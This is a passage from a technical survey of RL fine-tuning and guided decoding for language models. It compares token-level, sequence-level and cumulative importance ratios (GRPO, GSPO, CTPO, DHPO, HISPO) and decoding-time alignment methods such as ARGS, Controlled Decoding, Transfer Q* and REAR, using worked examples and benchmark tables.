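Zheng and colleagues give two arguments for the change. The first is that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, which is the whole response. The second is that a token ratio uses only one sample from its next-token distribution, so it adds noise instead of correcting the distribution. But the second argument applies to GSPO too, since it also has only one sample of each response and relies on averaging over the batch. The more serious problem with the token ratio, as the two-token example shows, is that it ignores the tokens before and after.

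### A response of 1,000 tokens

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the current policy makes each of them 1% more likely than the old policy did. With a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.2, GRPO clips nothing and weights every token by 1.01. The exact ratio for the whole response is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. GSPO uses the 1,000th root of this number, which is again 1.01.

GRPO's weight is therefore biased, so averaging over more responses does not remove the error. The exact ratio is unbiased, but its variance makes it useless at this length. The exact ratio always averages 1 over responses from the old policy, so at most one response in 21,000 can have a ratio of 21,000 or more. Most batches contain no such response, and in a batch that does, it outweighs the rest of the batch. If the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of their product over 1,000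 tokens is $1.01^{1000} - 1$, again about 21,000.

GSPO's ratio, like the reward, applies to the whole response. Taking the root solves the variance problem but makes the correction inexact. In the two-token example, GSPO's ratios are 0.93 for AA and AB, 1.41 for BA and 0.53 for BB, which give an estimated reward of 1.20, between the uncorrected 1.04 and the true 1.44. With the average reward as the baseline, these ratios do push the first token towards B, but less than half as strongly as the exact ratio.

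The root also lets the probability of a long response change far more than that of a short one before clipping applies. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues clipped $s_i$ to between 0.9997 and 1.0004. With this range, GSPO would clip the 1,000-token response if its advantage were positive. At the upper limit, the exact ratio is 1.5 for 1,000 tokens but 55 for 10,000 tokens.

### GSPO's results and mixture-of-experts models

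Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, splitting each batch into four updates. At equal compute, GSPO achieved higher training rewards and scored better on competition mathematics and two programming benchmarks. It clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned faster, which they take as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

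All the experiments in this section, which cover mathematics, programming and tool use, took their rewards from checkers that verify answers. The formulas also apply to a reward model trained on human preferences, but the results may not carry over. Chat responses, for instance, are often shorter, so small mismatches have less room to accumulate. If the ratio is 1.01 for each token, the exact ratio for a 200-token response is only 7.3.

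This comparison used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. After one update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response had changed, so a token's probability can jump even though the parameters have barely changed. GRPO failed to converge properly on this model without Routing Replay, which records the experts that the old policy used and reuses them when computing the new probabilities. GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay, because jumps in both directions largely cancel in a geometric mean over thousands of tokens. Training without Routing Replay saves memory and communication between machines.

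### Length normalisation

The GRPO and GSPO gradients both divide by $H_i$, the length of the response. GRPO does this explicitly, and in GSPO the factor comes from differentiating the $H_i$-th root in the importance ratio. Dividing by length favours short correct answers and long wrong ones, as an earlier section explained for GRPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that these two effects roughly balance in GRPO but not in GSPO. Developers often set the upper clipping limit further from 1 than the lower one, so GSPO discards more wrong answers than correct ones. The remaining correct answers then push the model towards shorter responses.

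When Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, responses grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by the response's length. With fresh responses, this restores the sum over tokens in the exact policy gradient. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, LUSPO scored up to 6.9 points higher than GSPO with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and up to 2.9 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter one. Response length also depends on the training data, as GSPO's responses grew longer too when Liu and colleagues added harder mathematics problems.

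### The token objective as an approximation

Several members of the GSPO team later gave a more favourable account of token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ and expand the product:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\delta_t$$

The approximation drops all products of two or more $\delta$ terms. Its right-hand side is the sum of the token ratios plus a constant, so the gradient of a token-level objective approximates the gradient of the true response-level objective, but only if the deviations are small over the whole response. With 1,000 tokens and a ratio of 1.0001 each, the approximation gives 1.1 and the exact product is 1.105. With ratios of 1.01, the approximation gives 11 and the exact product is about 21,000.

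The analysis separates two sources of deviation:

$$\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \times \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy as the generation software computes it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same policy in the training software. The first factor measures the numerical mismatch, and the second measures how outdated the sample is.

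Zheng and colleagues tested this on another 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with 4,096 mathematics problems and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. To make the mismatch large, they generated responses in 8-bit arithmetic and trained in 16-bit. When every response was fresh, the plain policy gradient with token ratios worked best. Dividing by length lowered the scores but left training stable. Without the ratios, training quickly collapsed.

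They then split each batch into two, four or eight updates, and training now needed both clipping and Routing Replay to stay stable. The drawback of Routing Replay is that it forces the model to use experts it might not have chosen, so training optimises a slightly different policy. Replaying the experts chosen in the training software worked better with two updates per batch, while replaying those chosen in the generation software worked better with four or eight. All the stable runs reached similar peak scores.

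These results weaken the case that a reward for the whole response requires a ratio for the whole response. Token ratios can work well if the policies stay close and the software reproduces the same probabilities. The experiments did not include GSPO, so they don't show which method is better under these conditions.

### Error bounds and response length

Trust-region theory asks how far a policy can move before an objective based on old samples stops being reliable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly the classical answer scales with length. Let $\delta$ be the largest KL divergence between the old and current next-token distributions at any prefix. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference between the true improvement and the improvement that the token objective predicts is at most

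$$H(H-1)\,\delta$$

The bound grows roughly with the square of the response length. Each position adds its own error, and the error at position $t$ grows with $t$ because the policies have already disagreed at $t-1$ earlier positions. For 4,096 tokens and $\delta = 0.0001$, the bound is 1,677, which is uninformative when the reward can't exceed 1.

Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds that grow as $H^{3/2}$ or $H$. Some also use the divergence between the two policies' distributions over complete responses, which can be much smaller than $H\delta$ if the policies disagree at only a few prefixes. In their numerical example, the best bound is 4.1, which is 409 times smaller than the classical bound but still above the maximum reward of 1. With the divergences held fixed, it would fall below 1 only for responses shorter than about 1,000 tokens.

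All of these bounds depend on the worst token, and clipping does not control that token well. Suppose the generation software gives a token probability 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, so the ratio is 900. If the advantage is negative, the minimum in the PPO objective keeps the unclipped term, and the numerical mismatch gives the token 900 times its normal weight. Trust region masking instead drops the entire response if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold.

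The guarantee for this method requires the divergence to stay below the threshold at every prefix the model could reach. When this condition holds, the mask has nothing to remove, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend using the share of accepted responses to test the condition, and value the mask for discarding the samples that distort the gradient most. In their experiment on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, masking kept training stable, while token clipping made it less stable than using token ratios alone. But the threshold was 0.05, 500 times the divergence in the numerical example, so the bounds give no useful guarantee for this run. The mask also rejects long responses more often, because they have more tokens that can exceed the threshold.

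A change to an early token affects everything the model writes afterwards, so *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes tighter limits for early tokens and a cap on the drift that accumulates over a prefix.

### Clipping without ratios

Clipping and weighting are separate uses of the ratio, so a method can discard tokens whose ratios have moved too far and weight the rest equally. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and varying delays between sampling and training. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, results were nearly identical with and without the ratio as a weight. REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Widening the range to 0.6 below and 2.0 above sped up training, which stayed stable except when all the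 responses came from the initial model. Results were similar for tool use with a 3-billion-parameter model.

Their explanation starts from the KL-regularised objective, with the current policy as the reference. At the optimum, a response's reward minus its implicit reward is the same for every response to a prompt. Taking a single gradient step on the squared violation of this condition gives the REINFORCE update with the group's average reward as the baseline. The derivation does not depend on which policy generated the responses.

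The sampling policy still matters. Yao and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn 0, 0.8 and 1, and a fixed old policy that chooses them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. Without ratios, the update pushes the second action up by 0.132 and the best action by only 0.042, because the old policy rarely tried the best one. The trained policy converges to the second action. If the current policy is uniform, exact ratios would change these pushes to 0.067 and 0.133.

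The finding that ratios are unnecessary as weights is compatible with the collapse that Zheng and colleagues saw without them, because the two experiments removed different corrections. Yao and colleagues removed the correction for outdated samples and kept clipping. Zheng and colleagues removed the correction for numerical mismatch in a much larger mixture-of-experts model, where clipping had no effect because all the samples were fresh. The evidence therefore supports clipping as the more important protection against moderately outdated samples, at least in small models. Yao and colleagues suspect that GSPO's ratio is also unnecessary, but they have only preliminary results.

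### Cumulative ratios

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, propose a ratio between the two extremes. Their method, CTPO, weights the token at position $t$ by the product of all ratios up to and including that position:

$$\rho_t^{\text{cum}} = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_k$$

The cumulative ratio corrects for how often each policy reaches the prefix and then chooses the token. It leaves out the ratios of later tokens, which average 1 and would only add variance. If the token ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1, as before, the cumulative ratio has a variance of 1.7 at token 100, compared with 21,000 for the full response.

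Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased gradient, but their proof assumes that the advantage depends only on the prefix and the chosen token and is correct for the current policy. CTPO, like GRPO, instead uses the reward of the whole response, which depends on how the old policy finished the text. In the two-token example, the first token's cumulative ratio is just its own ratio, so CTPO would still make A more likely, as GRPO does.

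Cumulative ratios drift further from 1 as the response goes on, so a fixed clipping range would mostly remove late tokens. In one analysis, a range of 0.5 to 5 clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones. CTPO therefore widens the range with position, from $e^{-0.025\sqrt{t}}$ to $e^{0.05\sqrt{t}}$. For the 1,000-token response with a positive advantage, the methods compare as follows:

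| Method | Weight before clipping | Upper limit | Tokens clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.01 for every token | 1.2 | none |
| GSPO | 1.01 for every token | 1.0004 | all |
| CTPO | from 1.01 to about 21,000 | from 1.05 to 4.9 | all after the 25th |

In the experiments, models solved competition mathematics problems with the help of a Python interpreter. These are the average scores on four benchmarks:

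| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| GSPO | 47.7% | 55.5% |
| CTPO with a fixed clipping range | not tested | 55.7% |
| CTPO | 51.4% | 58.8% |

With a fixed clipping range, CTPO does not meaningfully outperform GSPO on the larger model. Most of CTPO's gain on that model therefore depends on the clipping rule, which fits the finding that clipping matters more than the weights.

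### Hybrid and segment ratios

Min, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, combine GRPO's and GSPO's ratios in a weighted average:

$$m_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\,\rho_{i,t} + (1-w_{i,t})\,s_i$$

Their method, DHPO, clips each ratio separately before mixing. One version sets $w_{i,t}$ to 0.5. The other gives the token ratio more weight where the model is uncertain about the next token. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were:

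| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B (mixture of experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.7% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| GSPO | 39.3% | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| GMPO | 42.3% | 53.7% | 58.7% |
| CISPO | 43.8% | 54.7% | 52.4% |
| DHPO, equal weights | 42.6% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| DHPO, weights by uncertainty | 44.3% | 54.3% | 59.7% |

GMPO uses a geometric mean to dampen extreme token ratios, and CISPO clips the ratios but keeps every token in the gradient. The best version of DHPO beats the strongest alternative in each column, but only by 0.5 to 1.0 points. GRPO and GSPO are within a point of each other on all three models, so the choice between a token ratio and a response ratio made little difference here.

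A token's ratio measures how much its probability has changed since sampling, not whether the token helped, and every token in a response has the same advantage. Min and colleagues' claim that token ratios preserve detailed credit assignment is therefore misleading. DHPO may work better because it dampens extreme ratios, but this doesn't identify which tokens deserve credit.

One can also compute a ratio for each segment of a response. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) cuts responses where the model was unusually uncertain about the next token and takes the geometric mean of the token ratios within each segment. If the ratio is 1.02 for each of the first 500 tokens and 1 for each of the next 500, GSPO weights all of them by about 1.01, while HISPO weights the first half by 1.02 and the second by 1 if it cuts the response between them. HISPO also gives uncertain segments a larger share of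 the advantage.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, HISPO's average accuracy matched or beat the best of GRPO, GSPO and a GRPO variant on five of six mathematics benchmarks. When Lai-Dang and Shin sampled new answers from the same trained models, HISPO's average lead over GSPO was 0.25 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 2.0. Its share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 1.3 points higher, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.2. Both intervals include zero, and the experiments did not separate the effect of the segments from that of the uneven advantages.

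## Guiding generation one token at a time

Guided decoding changes a model's choices while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. It suits developers who can run a large model but can't afford to train it, and it lets them change the reward without a new training run. In the step-synchronous form, each search step selects one token:

1. The reference policy assigns a probability to each possible next token.
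2. A scorer rates the prefix that each candidate token would produce.
3. The method combines the two numbers and chooses a token.
4. The token joins the prefix, and the next step begins.

Under the soft Bellman equations, the ideal score is the soft value of each new prefix, or the reward once the response is complete. Sampling each token in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ then reproduces the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective, so guidance with this score would make RLHF training unnecessary. But soft values are hard to compute, so most methods use scores that are easier to obtain.

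### ARGS: a reward model at every step

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use an ordinary reward model as the scorer. At each step they take the $k$ most probable next tokens, append each one to the prefix, and run the reward model on the result. The score of token $v$ is

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s_t) + w\, r(s_t, v)$$

where $w$ is the weight on the reward. The greedy version picks the token with the highest score. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 and rewards 0.2 and 0.8. With $w = 1.5$, their scores are −0.21 and −0.004, so the less probable token wins. The stochastic version samples tokens in proportion to the exponential of the score. With $w = 1/\beta$, this has the form of the optimal policy, except that the reward model's output takes the place of the soft value.

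With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, ten candidates and $w = 1.5$, the greedy version raised the average reward on dialogue by 19.6% over ordinary greedy decoding. GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good in 64.3% of comparisons. The reward model that guided the text also scored it, so GPT-4's ratings are the better evidence. Using 40 candidates instead of ten made little difference. Raising $w$ increased the average reward up to a point, then lowered it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term rewards.

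### Scores for unfinished responses

The reward model in ARGS was trained only on complete responses. It can still score a prefix because its final layer computes the score from the network's state at the last token, wherever the text stops. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can minimize the Bradley–Terry loss while giving prefixes arbitrary scores, because the loss contains only the scores of complete responses.

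Suppose a reward model scores all four responses in the two-token example correctly but scores both one-token prefixes 0. The first token then keeps its reference probabilities, and guidance affects only the second. With $\beta = 1$, the objective is 1.24, below the optimal 1.25. If the reward model instead scores prefix A at 5 and prefix B at 0, guided sampling starts 99% of responses with A, and the objective drops to 0.45.

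The theorem shows that training doesn't rule out such scores, but a real network may still not produce them, because the same parameters process prefixes and complete responses. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that a reward model's scores for partial and finished responses to 50 dialogue prompts had a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. The partial scores are not arbitrary, but an early score leaves much of the final one unexplained. A correlation across prompts can also arise because some prompts get better answers than others, whereas guidance has to rank continuations of the same prefix.

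PARGS, the remedy from Rashid and colleagues, trains the reward model on prefixes. It cuts both responses in a preference pair to the same length, keeps the original label, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss. POET, described earlier, reuses labels similarly. With enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores should reflect how often responses starting with one beat responses starting with the other.

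These scores are meaningful but still differ from soft values. In the two-token example, a response that starts with A beats BA 30% of the time and BB 75% of the time. If the training responses come from the reference policy, A therefore beats B 52.5% of the time, and PARGS scores A higher by 0.10, although the optimal policy favours B. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not sample from any single RLHF policy. Computing the exact next-token probabilities would require summing over all possible continuations.

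They tested PARGS on 100 prompts per task and measured the average reward with a separate reward model:

| Method | Summarisation, GPT-2 large | General instructions, Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested |

These models are now old, so the comparison between methods matters more than the scores themselves. Training on prefixes helped in both settings. On English-to-German translation, ARGS scored below unguided greedy decoding and PARGS scored above it, though the differences were within the margin of error. With the larger model, best-of-10 scored far higher than the other methods, but it also requires more computation. Rashid and colleagues estimate that best-of-10 adds 900% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, while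 scoring ten candidates per token with a small reward model adds 47%.

### Controlled Decoding: learning the value of a prefix

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate network to predict the expected reward if the reference policy finishes the response:

$$V^{\text{ref}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

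"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" compares two ways of training this prefix scorer. CD-FUDGE, based on an earlier method called FUDGE, samples complete responses from the reference policy and uses the final reward as the target for every prefix. For the prefix B in the two-token example, the target is 1.95 when the response is BA and 0 when it is BB. The squared error is smallest when the scorer predicts the average, 0.97, which is the correct value.

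CD-Q uses the scorer's own predictions as targets. The target for a prefix is the average predicted value after one more token, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, and only complete responses use the actual reward. CD-Q can train on existing responses from any source, but training requires the reference policy's probabilities.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticises CD-FUDGE-style targets because each prefix receives the reward of a single continuation instead of an average over many. Individual targets are therefore noisy, but the noise averages out with enough data, and Mudgal and colleagues prove convergence under standard conditions. The 2026 paper proposes requiring only that the predictions along a response match its reward in aggregate. This reduces the noise but doesn't determine the value of each prefix, much as comparing complete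 responses doesn't determine how to divide credit within them.

The reward model itself can also learn to estimate value. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains it so that its score for each prefix equals the expected final score. The resulting model can serve as PPO's value function without further training.

#### Tokenwise and blockwise use

When applied token by token, Controlled Decoding samples each token with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\lambda V^{\text{ref}}}$, where $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. When applied in blocks, it samples $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each from the reference policy, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats from there. The user can start reading once the first block is chosen, instead of waiting for every candidate to be completed as in best-of-N.

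Mudgal and colleagues first rewarded a small PaLM 2 model for writing longer replies, an easily measured goal. At the same KL divergence, tokenwise guidance achieved a higher reward than DPO. Blockwise CD-Q did better still and matched best-of-50 with only six candidates per block. They measured divergence with an upper bound, which is 0.96 for each choice among six candidates and 2.93 for one choice among 50, so three blocks have about the same bound as best-of-50.

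On helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise guidance improved little on the trained baselines, while blockwise guidance improved on them substantially but still trailed best-of-N. Larger blocks generally worked better, up to the 32 tokens that Mudgal and colleagues tried. Errors in the scorer are a likely reason. On pairs of complete responses, it matched human labels 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. A single token rarely changes the expected reward much, so these errors can easily exceed the difference between two candidate tokens. The difference between two 32-token continuations is larger.

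A scorer trained for the smallest PaLM 2 model also worked with larger ones, and the researchers could adjust the balance between helpfulness and length during generation by combining the scores for each. But a learned value does not always produce better text than a raw reward model. In the summarisation test by Rashid and colleagues, CD-FUDGE averaged 0.32, well below the 1.57 of ARGS, which uses a raw reward model.

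### Reference values and soft values

Even a perfect estimate of $V^{\text{ref}}$ can favour the wrong token, because $V^{\text{ref}}$ assumes that guidance stops after the next token, but guidance continues to the end. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states the general rule that, for a search that keeps one prefix and returns one completion, the best score is the expected result under the policy that will actually finish the text. For the KL-regularised objective, the score must also subtract the penalty that this policy will incur, which leads to the soft value.

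In the two-token example, as an earlier section showed, the reference value ranks A first and the soft value ranks B first. The next table shows how much this matters. It uses $\beta = 1$ and exact scores for the second token, so the rows differ only in how they guide the first:

| Score for the first token | A | B | Probability of B first | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.242 |
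| Reference value | ln 3 ≈ 1.099 | (ln 7)/2 ≈ 0.973 | 0.469 | 1.231 |
| Soft value | ln 3 ≈ 1.099 | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | 0.571 | 1.253 |

Guidance by the reference value loses 0.021 of the objective, more than leaving the first token unguided.

The loss is small here because $\beta = 1$ allows only mild guidance. With $\beta = 0.1$, outputs start with B 22% of the time under guidance by the reference value and more than 99.9% of the time under guidance by the soft value, and the loss grows to 0.55. Stronger guidance by the reference value even lowers the expected reward, from 1.38 to 1.29. The decline that Khanov and colleagues saw at high weights could therefore occur even with exact reference values.

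Mudgal and colleagues prove that the sampling rule in Controlled Decoding is optimal for an objective that considers one token at a time, which they note is more restrictive than the sequence-level formulation. *Q♯* (2025) makes the stronger criticism that Controlled Decoding does not faithfully optimise the KL-regularised objective, and replaces the reference value with the soft value.

As shown earlier, $e^{V^*/\beta}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's continuations, so soft values can be learned without samples from the optimal policy. Q♯ therefore learns the distribution of final rewards after each prefix, rather than only its mean. In experiments, Q♯ achieved higher accuracy than Controlled Decoding with a smaller KL divergence.

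Rare successes make soft values hard to learn when $\beta$ is small. Suppose one continuation in a thousand earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The soft value is 0.31, but the estimate from a training set without the rare success is 0. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) addresses this problem by training a value function, sampling from the policy it guides, and retraining on the new responses. Each round can find better responses than the original policy would usually write.

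### Transfer Q*: borrowing an aligned model

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, use an existing model trained with DPO, which they call the baseline, to estimate how good a prefix is. Their method works as follows:

1. Take the ten most probable next tokens under the baseline.
2. Let the baseline finish the response after each of them.
3. Score the ten complete responses with the reward model.
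4. Sample a token in proportion to its baseline probability times $e^{\text{score}/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ controls the strength of the guidance, then discard the completions and repeat.

The reward model scores only complete responses, which avoids the problem that Rashid and colleagues identified. The baseline also completes a prefix more like a guided policy would. If the baseline is the optimal policy from the two-token example, the expected rewards are 1.10 after A and 1.70 after B, which correctly ranks B above A.

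The method requires a lot of compute. For a 200-token response, the completions add up to about 200,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 for best-of-10. With only one completion per candidate, the scores are also noisy.

The main theorem limits how far the guided policy's expected reward can fall below that of $\rho^*$, the policy with the highest expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{guided}}[r] \;\le\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha h$$

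Here $\beta$ is the coefficient used to train the baseline, and $h$ is the KL divergence of the guided policy from the baseline, summed over tokens.

The first term on the right concerns the baseline alone. Since the baseline maximises the KL-regularised objective, $\rho^*$ cannot do better on that objective, so its plain reward can exceed the baseline's by at most the KL penalty of $\rho^*$. The second term comes from the guidance. At each token, the guided choice maximises the expected reward of a baseline completion minus $\alpha$ times the divergence from the baseline. Keeping the baseline's probabilities is always possible and incurs no penalty, so any change must raise the expected reward by at least its penalty. Adding these gains over the response gives $\alpha h$.

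The two-token example shows that the bound can be loose. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, guidance raises the expected reward from the baseline's 1.44 to 1.67. The best possible reward is 1.95, so the gap is 0.27, while the bound is 1.29. The theorem is best read as a guarantee that guidance doesn't make the baseline worse. It also assumes exact expected rewards and an optimal baseline, whereas the algorithm uses one sample per candidate.

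The reward in the theorem also excludes the KL penalty. The baseline has already shifted its probabilities towards high rewards, and guidance shifts them again. In the example, this second shift lowers the KL-regularised objective from 1.25 to 1.16, below the 1.23 obtained with reference values. Transfer Q* ranks the prefixes correctly but moves further from the reference policy than the original objective justifies.

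In three tests with models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 rated Transfer Q* at least as good as DPO in 70–77% of comparisons and at least as good as Controlled Decoding in 65–67%. Chakraborty and colleagues did not have the code for Controlled Decoding, so they used an approximation without a trained scorer. Their main comparisons also leave out best-of-N sampling from the DPO model, a baseline that would show whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

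If the available baseline was trained for a different reward, the method reweights each completion by an importance ratio. The ratio covers the whole completion, so it has the same variance problem as the sequence-level ratios in the previous section.

### Alignment-aware decoding: a DPO model as the scorer

Guiding generation takes less compute when the reward model has the form of a language model. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains such a model on preference pairs and uses its log probability for each token as that token's reward. One forward pass scores every possible next token, whereas ARGS evaluates each candidate separately.

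A DPO model and its reference policy already provide such a score in the implicit reward of each token. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, choose the token with the highest ratio

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s_t)}$$

Likelihood search on a DPO model can pick the worse of two responses if the reference policy strongly favours it. In the earlier example, the better response has a ratio of 2.32 and the worse one 0.85, so ranking by ratio picks the better response.

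On its own, the ratio is unreliable for rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, even if it makes no sense in the sentence. Alignment-aware decoding therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. If the most likely token has probability 0.6, the method excludes every token below 0.06.

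Choosing the token with the highest ratio at each step doesn't guarantee the highest total reward. If token A leads to responses with rewards 2 and 0, and token B leads to two responses with reward 1.8, B has the higher soft value when $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy is uniform. The method picks B and can no longer reach the reward of 2. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* argues more generally that learned scores usually aren't enough to discard a prefix safely.

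The table gives the share of comparisons that alignment-aware decoding won. Emulated fine-tuning, the closest competitor in the automatic tests, adds a multiple of the same log ratio to the reference policy's log probabilities.

| Opponent | OLMo 2 7B, AI judge | OLMo 2 13B, AI judge | Llama 3B, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, greedy | 91.6% | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| DPO model, greedy | 71.5% | 75.2% | 58.7% |
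| Best-of-2 from the DPO model | 64.6% | 65.2% | 73.5% |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 58.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% |

Alignment-aware decoding had a 58.7% win rate over greedy DPO in the human study, but this figure is uncertain because the study's 502 judgements were spread over five methods. Berdoz and colleagues also ran tests in which reward models scored the responses. On two of three datasets, even best-of-50 did not match alignment-aware decoding. On the third, best-of-4 matched it but used about twice the computation.

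The method needs two forward passes per token and access to the reference policy. It also depends on DPO having worked well. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on one dataset, it won only 44% of comparisons with greedy DPO. Results with PPO-trained models were mixed.

### REAR: strengthening a preference in the prompt

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, apply a log ratio to a single model with two different prompts. Suppose a user asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics and adds that they dislike games. The model's probabilities with and without that added preference $p$ show how strongly it affects each token. REAR scores a response by

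$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \Big[\log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) + \lambda\big(\log \pi(y_t \mid s_t, p) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the REAR score is the ordinary log probability given the full prompt. The default is $\lambda = 20$. Suppose one response has log probability −50 without the preference in the prompt and −52 with it, while another has −60 without it and −58 with it. The first response is more likely under either prompt, but REAR scores it −90 and the second −20.

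The derivation splits the reward for which the model is optimal into one part for the question and one for the preference, then increases the weight of the preference part. This split always exists because any language model is optimal for some token-level reward. As in DPO, the terms for intermediate prefixes cancel when summed over the response. Experiments are needed to test whether the preference part captures what the user wants.

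REAR uses token probabilities but does not select token by token. Zhang and colleagues use it to choose among 16 complete responses, or among partial ones in a tree search. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on PrefEval, which tests whether answers respect preferences that the user stated earlier:

| Method | Score with an explicit preference |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 67.0 |
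| Linear Alignment (adjusts each token) | 64.2 |
| Amulet (adjusts each token) | 68.5 |
| Best-of-16, judged by the model itself | 69.0 |
| Best-of-16 with REAR | 74.1 |
| Tree search with REAR | 77.7 |

Best-of-16 generates far more text than the two methods that adjust each token, so the fairest comparison for best-of-16 with REAR is best-of-16 judged by the model itself. REAR's 5.1-point lead in that comparison must come from better scoring. The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. With 100 unrelated conversation turns between the preference and the question, tree search with REAR scored 7.2 and greedy decoding scored 4.0, so REAR helped, but the model still failed to follow most preferences.

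Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on mathematics, with a suitable instruction as the preference. REAR generally selected correct answers more often than majority voting. Rephrasing the instruction made little difference, but using an unrelated instruction removed the gain, which suggests that the score depends on the content of the preference.

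## Search and training steps that do not match tokens

Guided decoding with one token per step needs a score for every candidate at every position, and one token rarely changes the expected reward much. In step-asynchronous search, steps do not match single tokens. One step may select several tokens, such as a sentence. The search may also make several decisions to choose one token, or go back and change text already generated. This differs from asynchronous reinforcement learning, where different machines generate responses and update the model at the same time. Most of the searches below follow fixed rules, but IT-PO, covered in the next section, learns a tree-search policy from preferences.

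### Blocks as actions

A semi-Markov decision process is an MDP whose actions can last for different numbers of time steps. *MA-RLHF* (2024) applies this idea to preference training and calls such actions macro actions. Each macro action has a policy that picks its tokens, an initiation set of states in which it may start, and a termination condition that determines when it ends.

Suppose the model writes a block $b$ of $\ell$ tokens after the prefix $s$, which produces the prefix $s'$. The probability of the block is the product of its token probabilities, and its reward $R(s,b)$ is the sum of its token rewards. The value of a prefix under a policy $\pi$ then satisfies

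$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s,b) + V(s')\big]$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a block of length $\ell$ would multiply $V(s')$ by $\gamma^{\ell}$. RLHF normally sets $\gamma$ to 1, so the block's length doesn't affect this multiplier.

The soft value has the same form:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid s)\, e^{(R(s,b) + V^*(s'))/\beta}$$

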